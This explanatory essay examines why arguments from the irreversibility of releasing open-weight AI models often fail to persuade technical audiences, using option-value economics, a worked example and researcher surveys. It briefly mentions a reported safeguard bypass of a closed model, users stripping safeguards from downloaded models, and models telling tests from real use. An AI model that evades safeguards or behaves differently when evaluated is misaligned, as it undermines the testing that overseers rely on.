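# Why arguments from irreversibility often fail to persuade technical audiences about AI model release

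## What does it mean to say that a model release cannot be undone?

A developer who lets the public download an AI model cannot get the copies back. According to the irreversibility argument, developers should therefore withhold their most capable models or at least delay publishing them. Many people who build and study such models accept the fact but reject the conclusion.

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a release can be reversed. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August 2026, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, concedes that a published model is "beyond the original developer's control". The signatories still reject a ban because, they argue, defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers have. People disagree about what follows from irreversibility, partly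 because they apply the word "irreversible" to the release, to the spread of an ability and to the damage.

### Weights and levels of access

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that a program adjusts repeatedly during training until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The result is a set of computer files, usually under 256 gigabytes in total, which is small enough for people to pass around without leaving a trace, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023).

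An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but that term traditionally implies a permissive licence, and most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, only some of which a developer can revoke.

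| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | There is none to end |
| Hosted | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| Access through code | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further for their own needs, through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
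| Open weights | Download the model and run it themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and reuse the training materials, within a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | No |

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), developers lose control of a model once users can download its weights. Publishing the data and code as well makes the model easier to study or rebuild, but the developer has already lost control by then. A licence does not restore it. Seger and colleagues note that developers have trouble detecting licence breaches once a model is on the open internet, and that someone planning serious harm will not care about the terms.

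A company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but it cannot close the model again. Some companies open their models by staged release, publishing in steps with time between them to look for harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because they cannot be reversed. The description is somewhat more credible because several of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself.

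### What the developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it. The company can also limit how many requests each user makes, investigate abuse, cut off an account, improve the safeguards quickly or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy.

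Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and reports over 3 million downloads a month for the open model. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but nobody could have forced them to. Seger and colleagues point out that a person who wants to exploit a flaw has an incentive to keep the flawed version. People who download a model can also remove the safeguards its developer built in.

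Some control remains after a model is released. Most people download models from websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. Companies that run open-weight models for customers know which models those customers use, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers could arrange some monitoring with these companies. None of these measures affects copies on private machines.

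### Irrevocable release, lasting spread and irreversible harm

A release is irrevocable when the developer cannot withdraw the copies it has distributed. This is a property of publishing, and it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models.

A capability has spread permanently when the people who want it can get it, from this model or any other, and nobody can stop them. Whether that has happened depends on what else is available and how much the capability costs to use.

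Harm is irreversible when nobody can repair it, as when someone dies. The harm from a stolen password can usually be repaired. An irrevocable release may lead to irreversible harm, repairable harm, or no harm at all.

Suppose a developer published a language model years ago and nobody runs it any more. The developer still cannot recall it, so the release is fully irrevocable. But the model caused no harm, and its abilities are now widely available from newer models, as they would have been without the release. Training a model to match GPT-3, the most powerful model available in June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million then and, in theory, $450,000 by September 2022, according to estimates that Seger and colleagues cite. Someone who has watched many releases end this way has a fair reason not to be alarmed when told that a release "can never be taken back".

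Publishing a model also does not make its capabilities usable by everyone at once. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, the practical ability to use what someone has released. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at full precision and full context length takes twelve specialised chips, which cost at least $300,000 before servers. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-funded groups. The expense probably only delays wider access, since hardware improves and developers produce smaller models that imitate the large ones, but the delay can matter if defenders use it.

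A leak makes a release irrevocable even if the developer never decided to publish the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case. Within about a week someone had leaked them, and users kept sharing copies over peer-to-peer networks despite the company's objections. Whether a leak also spreads a capability permanently depends on what other models offer. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, though they doubt that current security would stop the most sophisticated attackers. Leaks and theft matter to the irreversibility argument because withholding a model preserves the choice of whether to release it only while the weights stay secret.

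The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can withdraw it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, having learned of a way round the model's safeguards, ordered the company to deny access to all foreign nationals. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling the model for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July with a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. No publisher of an open-weight model could have obeyed such an order. Withdrawal can also affect more people than the order covers, as it did here because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

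The abilities that had caused alarm about Fable 5 were still available in other models after it was withdrawn. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities, although the company had an interest in that result and tested only what the bypass had exposed. Other developers also copy some of a closed model's abilities while it is in service by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

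Closed models can also cause irreversible harm. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it stopped further damage, but it could not have repaired any injury a user had already done to himself. An irrevocable release also limits the developer's ability to prevent further harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers cannot stop this by switching the models off.

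### The argument in numbered form

Its advocates state the irreversibility argument in different ways, but most versions fit one pattern:

1. A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights.
2. People may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after its release.
3. The harm from those abilities could be very large.
4. Waiting keeps the choice open, since the developer can still publish later. (Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known option value.)
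5. So the developer should withhold the model, or delay it.

Seger and colleagues give the fullest statement of the argument, writing that "there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize". They add that developers have often discovered a model's capabilities only after deployment, and that users can add new ones by further training, so a safe result in testing may not hold after publication. Their examples of very large harm are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They thought that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the most extreme risks, and they expected only certain later, more powerful models to be "too risky to open-source, at least initially". The qualifier "at least initially" reflects the fourth premise, that such a model may become safe to publish once society has better defences.

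In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their argument on the spread of a capability. They compare the weights of models that could help build weapons of mass destruction to a published recipe for a biological weapon: "If such model weights become publicly available, they are irreversibly proliferated". They propose an international prohibition on publishing models that match expert virologists. Their proposal does not rely on late discovery, because it applies to an ability that testers have already found, and it relies little on the value of waiting, because it is a prohibition. But it relies heavily on the assumption that terrorists could not get the same ability elsewhere.

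Bengio and colleagues give premises for the argument from irreversibility but don't draw its conclusion. "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled," they write, and they warn that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Their remit excludes specific policy recommendations, but they do say that developers should not publish weights without first evaluating the risks, and that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

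Repeating the first premise tells people on the other side of the debate nothing new, because they already accept it in almost the same words. Kapoor and colleagues write that "open release of model weights is irreversible", and then argue that existing research does not show how much danger such releases add. Amodei writes that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", but says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

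The four premises do not yield the conclusion by themselves. They say nothing of what is lost by waiting, and a developer who delays a useful model also imposes costs, some of which nobody can recover. Seger and colleagues try to fill the gap by arguing that other arrangements, such as supervised access for researchers and auditors, can deliver many of the benefits of openness at less risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar line, proposing tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. The main objections divide according to the step they attack:

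- Nobody can undo a release: few deny this, but many open-source developers count it as a benefit, because no company can take away a tool they depend on.
- Dangers may appear only afterwards: careful testing, including tests of deliberately altered versions, may find them before release.
- The harm could be very large: what matters is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible, and critics add that earlier alarms proved exaggerated.
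- Waiting keeps the choice open: it does not if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime.
- So withhold or delay: waiting deprives defenders and researchers of the model and leaves control with a few large companies.

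## When does irreversibility justify waiting?

In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that a planner can develop or leave alone. Development destroys the wilderness for good, but a planner who leaves it alone can still develop it later. Nobody knows how much people will value the wilderness in future, but the planner expects to learn more with time.

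A planner who compares only the expected benefits of developing and preserving land will develop too readily, because only preservation lets them act on what they learn later. Economists call this extra value of preservation quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974 and named it the irreversibility effect. It holds even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes, so it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

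The case for waiting depends on more information becoming available. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists three conditions in its account of cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. An advocate who shows only that a release is permanent and its effects uncertain has not shown that there is an opportunity to learn more.

Waiting also has disadvantages. A company deciding whether to build a factory faces the same problem as the planner. Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that the company should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

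### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to publish its weights now or in a year. The public gains a benefit b for each of the next two years that the model is available. The model is dangerous with probability p, and if it is, publishing it causes a single loss of H. A year of testing detects the danger with probability d. Somebody else releases an equally dangerous model with probability q, whatever this developer does.

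If the developer publishes now, the public gets two years of benefit and bears the full risk:

Release now = 2b − pH

If the developer waits, the public gets nothing in the first year. What happens in the second year depends on the tests:

- With probability pd, the model is dangerous and the tests reveal it. The developer withholds the model permanently, but the public still suffers H if somebody else releases a similar one. The expected loss is pdqH.
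- With probability 1 − pd, the tests find nothing. The developer publishes and the public gains b. The model may still be dangerous, because the tests miss a danger with probability p(1 − d), so the expected loss is p(1 − d)H.

Adding these together gives:

Wait = (1 − pd)b − p(1 − d)H − pdqH

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the advantage of waiting:

Wait − release now = (1 − q)pdH − (1 + pd)b

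The first term is the harm that waiting prevents, which is zero unless the model is dangerous, the tests detect the danger and nobody else releases an equivalent model. The second term is the benefit that waiting gives up, which is one year of benefit for certain and a second year if the tests find a danger.

If p = 0.02, H = 1000 and b = 10, publishing now brings benefits of 20 and an expected loss of 20, so its expected value is zero. With no rivals, never publishing is also worth zero, so the two options are equal. Waiting for a perfect test is worth 9.8, all of which comes from being able to act on the result. Waiting can be better even when publishing now has a positive expected value. If H were 900, publishing now would be worth 2, but waiting would still be worth 9.8.

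The advantage is fragile, as the table shows. In every row p = 0.02 and b = 10.

| Case | H | d | q | Harm prevented | Benefit given up | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, no rival | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 10.2 | +9.8 |
| Rival as likely as not | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.2 | −0.2 |
| Test misses half of dangers | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 10.1 | −0.1 |
| Both problems | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 10.1 | −5.1 |
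| Both, with ten times the harm | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 10.1 | +39.9 |
| The same, with a rival almost certain | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | −9.1 |

With both problems present, waiting is the better choice only if H is much larger, above 2,020. If a rival's release is almost certain (q = 0.99), H has to exceed 101,000, and if it is completely certain, no value of H justifies waiting. So two people can agree that a catastrophe would be immense and still disagree about waiting, because they disagree about how likely a rival's release is.

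The second row also shows that information can be valuable without being worth waiting for. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning once someone has decided to wait from the net value of waiting to learn. When a rival has a 50% chance of releasing, a developer who waits does 9.8 better with the test than without it. But waiting without a test is 10 worse than publishing now, so the net value of waiting for the test is −0.2.

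### What the example leaves out

The example's least obvious simplification is that the rival's model brings all of the harm but none of the benefit. If the rival would instead publish an equally useful model this year, the public would get the same benefits and run the same risks whether or not the first developer waited. The decision would then matter only if no rival appeared, and the advantage of waiting would become (1 − q) times 9.8. With q = 0.5 that is 4.9, so waiting is still better.

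"Someone else will release it anyway" is a better argument for release from a company's point of view than from society's. A company that waits loses its users to the rival, but those users still have a model. For society, the argument works only to the extent that the rival's model is as dangerous as the withheld one but less useful, or arrives after a long delay.

In the example, the developer also publishes after every clean test, which is sometimes a mistake. When the tests miss half of all dangers, a clean result lowers the probability of danger only from 2% to about 1%. The expected loss from publishing is then about 10.1, slightly more than the remaining benefit of 10, so a sensible developer would keep the model closed. Waiting would then be worth the same as publishing now. If H is far larger, an unreliable test can't justify publishing, and the delay becomes permanent unless somebody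 invents a better test.

A third simplification is the assumption that a withheld model is useless. The developer can offer it as a hosted service while waiting. If the service provided half of the benefits without the danger, the loss from waiting would be 5.1 instead of 10.2, and waiting would be better than publishing by 4.9 even with q = 0.5. The size of the loss depends heavily on how good the alternatives to publication are, and open-source developers and AI companies disagree about that.

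Other assumptions matter less or are easier to correct. The example leaves out false alarms, which would lead the developer to withhold some harmless models, and the possibility that someone steals the weights during the year. It treats a benefit next year as equal to one today. It also assumes p is known, although nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe.

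### When the effect fails

The irreversibility effect is easiest to prove when the choice is all or nothing. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves this case in a few lines and calls the proof trivial. The prospect of better information can only raise the value of the option that keeps a choice open, and it doesn't change the value of the option that closes it. So if waiting was already the better choice, it remains so when better information is expected.

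Epstein also found that the effect holds for some choices about how much to do. Suppose a planner can pave any share of some farmland now and pave more later, but can never restore a paved field. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land the planner should pave now. But the prospect of learning is a reason to hold back only if some finding could change what the planner does next. Likewise, an AI developer gains nothing by waiting for test results if it will publish the model whatever they show, or if it will never publish it.

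For other choices of degree, the effect can reverse. Epstein considers a person who divides their wealth between spending now and saving for an investment whose return is uncertain. Expecting to learn more about the return soon gives them a reason to save more in the meantime, because money spent is gone. But better information also lets them manage their savings better, so they can worry less about the future and spend more today. The net effect depends on a number that measures the person's aversion to risk. Better information increases saving if that number is below 1, reduces it if the number is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

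In Epstein's last case, a firm orders machines now and hires workers later, once it knows more about the price of its product. If workers can't easily replace machines, the prospect of better information leads the firm to order more machines, even though it can't cancel the order.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, including in problems where they had thought Epstein's test did not apply. But it also confirms that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods, as in the savings example.

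Publishing a set of weights is close to all or nothing, so these exceptions do little to weaken the case for delaying a single release. They matter more for decisions about scale, such as how fast to build more capable models or how many to publish. A developer who expects society to learn quickly how to handle misuse might reasonably publish more now, just as Epstein's saver might spend more.

### Learning by releasing

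Developers also learn by publishing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns about a technology both as time passes and as it scales the technology up. Waiting delays the gains and may not produce the evidence that scaling up does, but the company can't undo the scaling if that evidence is unfavorable.

They recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned, how much more the company would gain from success than society would, or how much less it would lose from failure. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would always have reason to stick to later.

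The model assumes that the scale of a technology can never fall, which fits open weights better than hosted services. For open weights, it supports publishing weaker models first and watching what people do with them. The developer learns too late to protect anyone from the released model, but can use the lessons when deciding about the next one. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't treat their result as a case for stopping. Looking back from 2026, they judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

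### Who has to wait?

Withholding a model delays some people more than others. In the worked example a model is either public or not, but a government or a well-funded criminal group may obtain a similar model by theft or distillation while a small hospital's security team can't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formalizes this difference and concludes that withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In its illustrative baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take about 1.43.

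That doesn't settle whether to publish, because a public release also helps unskilled wrongdoers who would otherwise have had nothing. Commey compares keeping the model under controlled access, giving selected defenders early access before a public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. Early access does slightly better than publishing with safeguards under the baseline assumptions. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards is best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

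These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The useful result is that each policy is best under some set of assumptions. There may be a speed of substitution above which publishing is better than controlled access, as in the worked example. But Commey also shows that if the irreversible loss is large enough, controlled access is better however fast attackers find substitutes.

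Delaying a release protects people only if defenders use the time to prepare. Commey calculates the probability that selected defenders put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only about 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely barely helps, because attackers usually find a substitute first.

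*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds that giving defenders a new model first remains the best strategy across the range of costs it examines, because the gap in capability between defenders and attackers is what matters. But its inputs are estimates from a panel of language models, so it is better evidence about how the argument works than about how long a delay should be.

### Irreversibility on both sides

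Withholding a model can also cause irreversible losses. Some patients may die before researchers find a treatment that the model would have helped them discover. A start-up that can't afford access to a closed model may go out of business. During a long delay, a few companies may gain control of a market, or of a technology that governments depend on, and become hard to dislodge. The OECD points out more generally that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, as when a country has paid for a fishing fleet that has no other use.

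Commey also allows for permanent losses under controlled access, including a security breach at the provider, political capture and a failure that affects every user of the service. The baseline sets these losses at zero. When Commey varies them, controlled access is the best policy in 25.8% of combinations where the losses are in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% where they are in the highest. Counting permanent losses on both sides instead of one can therefore change which policy is best.

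The worked example can include them too. Suppose that a year's delay has a probability r of causing a lasting loss L, such as a permanent concentration of power. The advantage of waiting becomes:

(1 − q)pdH − (1 + pd)b − rL

With a perfect test, no rival and H = 1000, waiting came out ahead by 9.8. If delay carries a 1% chance of a lasting loss as large as H, waiting comes out behind by 0.2. An advocate of waiting who counts small chances of permanent harm from release therefore has to count small chances of permanent harm from delay too, along with its ordinary, temporary harms.

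The word "irreversible" doesn't show which losses belong in the new term. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes. He distinguishes two meanings that are more useful, one about the value of staying flexible and the other about losses that are different in kind from others, or even unique. A year without a useful model is irreversible only in the trivial sense, and is already included in b in the example. A market that has settled on three suppliers fits the first useful meaning, because it has lost some flexibility. A death fits the second, whether a released model caused it or a delayed treatment failed to prevent it.

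The harms of publishing a model and of withholding it are comparable when they are similar in size and people have a similar chance of correcting them. Withholding a model can concentrate control in one company, but this often happens gradually, and governments can respond by regulating the company, breaking it up or requiring it to share its technology. The developer can also publish the model later. Waiting therefore has some advantage, since there are no similar remedies once a model is published. But the developer decides whether to publish later, and a company that profits from exclusive control may never do so. The public benefits from this option only if someone else can make the company publish, or if the company has committed in advance to conditions under which it will.

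### Precaution and catastrophe

Many treaties and laws contain some form of the precautionary principle, which holds, roughly, that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. The strongest form of the principle bans anything that might cause irreversible harm, and it gives no guidance about whether to release an AI model. It would forbid both publishing the model, because criminals might use it, and withholding it, because defenders might need it.

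*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) replaces the broad precautionary principle with two narrower ones. The first is that regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. This applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to law and has the same limit, which is that the option can cost more than it is worth. The second is that governments should take special precautions against the worst outcomes when some of them are catastrophic.

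*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for the second principle. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a low-probability catastrophe. Politicians may unjustifiably delay precautions when the costs are immediate and the benefits are far in the future. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, so they can't calculate expected value in the ordinary way.

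All three could apply to AI, but the third can also be used against waiting. If nobody can estimate p, nobody can show that it is high enough to matter. In the worked example, with a perfect test and no rivals, a danger with a probability of one in a million justifies waiting only if H exceeds about 10 million, a million times the yearly benefit. Someone can always imagine a loss that large, so an argument that relies on the size of H alone would stop the release of even a very weak model. Most machine-learning researchers would take that as a sign that the argument is flawed. The same argument would also justify release, since one can imagine a catastrophe that only the withheld model could have prevented.

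The risk of catastrophe justifies delaying a model's release only if there is specific evidence that the model adds to the danger, withholding it would reduce that danger substantially, and the loss would be far greater than anything delay could plausibly cause. A pandemic that kills millions of people is far worse than a year of slower software development, so it meets the last condition. It may not meet that condition if delay could lead to a permanent dictatorship, because people would have little chance to correct either mistake. The decision then depends on how likely each outcome is, and people who fear concentrated power more than terrorism will reach a different answer from those who fear terrorism more, by the same reasoning.

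The calculation is simpler once testers have found a danger. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a prohibition for this situation. They accept that publishing weights has clear benefits and call for a "rigorous cost-benefit analysis" of each decision. The option value is zero because there is nothing left to learn, so the developer is choosing between publishing and withholding permanently. Withholding is better if (1 − q)H is greater than 2b. With H = 1000 and b = 10, that is true as long as the probability that somebody else releases an equivalent model is below 98%.

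## How do AI researchers judge release decisions?

Most AI researchers lean towards openness but don't treat it as an absolute rule. In surveys since 2019, they have also expressed concern about misuse and supported discussing possible harm before publication. But few of the questions dealt with the weights of highly capable models, so the answers are mostly indirect evidence of how researchers would judge the irreversibility argument.

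### What researchers expect each other to share

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues found in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that researchers distinguish between describing a model and sharing the model itself. In September and October 2019 they emailed a survey to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of it.

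Each respondent rated three aspects of research, drawn at random from seven, on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that researchers "are encouraged to share", and a 4 meant that they "need a very strong reason not to share".

| Aspect of research | Mean rating | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 172 |
| Results | 4.63 | 174 |
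| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 161 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 153 |
| Code | 3.74 | 143 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 173 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 143 |

Of those who rated the high-level description, 84% said researchers must always share it, while 22% said the same of the trained model. The 22% figure is based on 143 answers and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Researchers therefore come close to treating openness as an absolute for ideas and findings, but not for models.

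Fear of misuse may have had little to do with this. Zhang and colleagues did not ask for reasons, and code and training data received nearly the same ratings as models. Researchers can have ordinary reasons for withholding all three: an employer owns the code, the data is private, or preparing the files takes too long.

A mean of 3.46 is also still on the side of sharing. A researcher who chooses 4 will listen to a case for withholding a model but expects a strong reason. Irreversibility alone is a weak one, because it applies equally to the harmless models that most of these researchers want published, so they need to hear how the model in question differs from those.

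Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave trained models a mean rating of 4.04, compared with 3.29 for Europe and 3.16 for North America. Each group has only 34 to 45 people, but the gap between Asia and North America is probably too wide to be due to chance.

These answers date from 2019, when a "trained model" was often something a research group had built for a paper, and OpenAI was still partway through its staged release of GPT-2, a text generator. Academics made up 80% of respondents, compared with 68% of a sample of those who did not reply. This may have raised the ratings slightly, since academics gave trained models 3.54 and industry researchers gave them 3.05, although Zhang and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups in attitudes to sharing.

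### Review before publication

In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about pre-publication review, which they defined as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has "some chance of adverse impacts". The discussion would have to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to affect decisions such as whether to publish parts of the research.

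Zhang and colleagues told respondents to consider the time such review would take researchers. 59% still agreed that machine-learning institutions should practise it (20% strongly), while 33% disagreed and 6% didn't know. Respondents could not choose a neutral answer, which probably led some undecided people to agree or disagree.

The support for review before publication suggests that many researchers already give some weight to irreversibility. If authors could fully retract a model, they could publish it first and discuss any harm when it appeared. But supporting review does not commit researchers to accepting its result, and reviewers could approve every model.

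Respondents who knew more about AI safety research, or who wanted it prioritised more, were more likely to support review but were not significantly less in favour of sharing. However, Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's ratings across three aspects of research, which could hide a difference of opinion about trained models alone.

Specialists have endorsed many other precautions. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues asked a group of experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta should do. *New Survey*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports broad consensus on many safety and governance practices. However, the experts were not a sample of researchers at large. They also rated the statements one at a time, so they didn't have to say what they would give up for each precaution. For example, someone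 can support both careful testing and wide access without saying which matters more when they conflict.

### Worries about misuse

A much larger survey followed in the summer of 2024. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers posted since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis covers only about 4.3% of those invited. Respondents worked in 92 countries, but they had to answer in English, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (Tech Brew, *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 2025), so the results reflect opinion in mid-2024.

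At that time, 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 33% thought the two were about equal, according to Tech Brew. Only 9% thought the risks were greater.

Respondents were optimistic even though they recognized possible harms. Given a list of ways AI could harm people, 77% picked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Among 3,718 written answers, the largest category was malicious use, at 10.6%. Another 9.9% described incorrect or inappropriate use, and about 3% named existential risk.

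The 3% includes only researchers who named existential risk as their single greatest worry, so it leaves out those who take the risk seriously but worry more about something else. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked for probabilities instead. Field (2025) summarizes the results in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reporting that roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a one-in-ten chance. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for forecasts hides how uncertain and divided they are.

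Both results can be right. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still name misinformation as the most pressing problem, because it is already happening. So opponents of withholding models can't use the 3% to show that researchers dismiss catastrophe, nor does the 40% let advocates claim that researchers consider it the most pressing problem.

### Why worry need not lead to withholding

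Many of researchers' worries have little to do with publishing weights. A company can use a closed model to replace workers, and a closed chatbot can give people false information or treat them unfairly. Withholding the weights would prevent none of this. Even the category "misuse" in the 2024 survey includes mistakes by well-meaning people. A researcher can share these worries and still think withholding weights is the wrong remedy. Regulation is one alternative, and a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that experts and the public both wanted more of it.

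Many AI researchers who expect serious harm also expect large benefits. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 40.9% of these scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public.

Researchers can fear a catastrophe from AI and still approve of their field. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language technology, about a third of respondents thought that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, according to IFLScience. Most of that third, 23% of all respondents, also agreed that their field has a positive effect on the world overall. An argument that describes only the possible loss from a release leaves out the benefits that these researchers also weigh.

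Researchers also have to consider who keeps a withheld model, usually the company that built it. Zhang and colleagues asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Technology companies averaged 0.98 and the US government 0.94, while non-governmental scientific organisations averaged 2.12. OpenAI averaged 1.50, higher than the other companies but still below "a fair amount of trust".

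Later surveys had similar results. In the 2022 metasurvey, 74% thought the private sector had too much influence on the field, and a majority of the 2024 respondents said industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. Concentration of power, profit-driven development and the behaviour of large technology companies together account for up to 9.2% of their written answers about their greatest worry, nearly as many as malicious use.

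Someone with these views has reason to be suspicious when a company says its model is too dangerous to publish, since the company also profits from being the only one to have it. They may accept the irreversibility argument more easily if an independent scientific body makes the decision. This is only a guess from the trust ratings, because respondents were not judging a release when they gave them.

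### Responsibility for misuse

About two-thirds of the 2024 respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, which seems to favour caution about release. But O'Donovan and colleagues found some signs that researchers believe in a division of moral labour, in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for how people use it. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists responsibility for the safe use of AI as a subject on which researchers and the public disagree.

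The two findings are easier to reconcile if university researchers think of "the people who create AI systems" as someone else, such as the staff of large companies. The question also doesn't specify what responsibility requires. A responsible developer might withhold a dangerous model, or might publish it with better safeguards and pay compensation if something goes wrong, although compensation is a poor answer to irreparable harm.

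Researchers refuse some work because of how others would use it. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 58% of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons strongly opposed other researchers working on them. The figure was 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to research such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to.

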